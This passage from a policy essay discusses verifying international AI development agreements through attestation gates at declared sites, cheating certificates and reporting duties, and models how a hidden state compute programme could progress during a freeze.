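The other states must also be able to see that an accusation is fair. *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes improving the covert-adversary model by giving a party that detects cheating a certificate that it can show to others without revealing its own secrets. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. Evidence from spies would be harder to share, but signed training records might allow something similar if a third country could confirm that a company had signed two contradictory accounts of the same run.

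Proving that a company cheated doesn't prove that its government knew. The RAND paper proposes requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Governments would then have a good reason to watch their developers, because reporting a violation promptly would make them look innocent and staying silent would make them look complicit. But a guilty government that expected discovery could report its own developer first and blame it for everything.

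### A gate for declared sites only

An attestation gate between rival states would work best at the sites they declare, where it could check cryptographic tokens. Detecting hidden sites would still depend on chip tracking and intelligence.

The argument for accepting this is that a state that cheated would have to build a second AI programme with separate chips, power and staff. It would be smaller and slower than the declared programme, and any part of it could reveal the cheating. Daley adds that even a limited agreement could provide warning. In the arrangement he examines, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. Both might accept this if they feared surprise more than they valued secrecy, but a state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

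NIPP, a US think tank on defence policy, rejects the comparison with arms control. It says that inspectors can count and limit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through chips, factories, talent and energy. It also warns that China gains if everyone else slows down while China tries to speed up. A state that always obeyed an attestation gate could fall behind a rival that obeyed it only where inspectors were looking.

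Even a small hidden programme could gain a dangerous lead over a rival that had stopped completely. In Gan's model, four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a hidden site with one twenty-fifth of the declared computing power would progress at one-fifth of full speed if it had a copy of the same models. During a three-year freeze, it could make about seven months' worth of full-speed progress, even without adding chips.

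The same hidden site would be a much smaller threat if declared development continued under the gate. If reviews slowed the honest state to half speed, it would still progress two and a half times as fast as the hidden site. A gate limited to declared sites is therefore easier to justify as a way to slow development and give warning than as a way to enforce a halt. Before a halt, rivals would need much better evidence that no large hidden sites exist.
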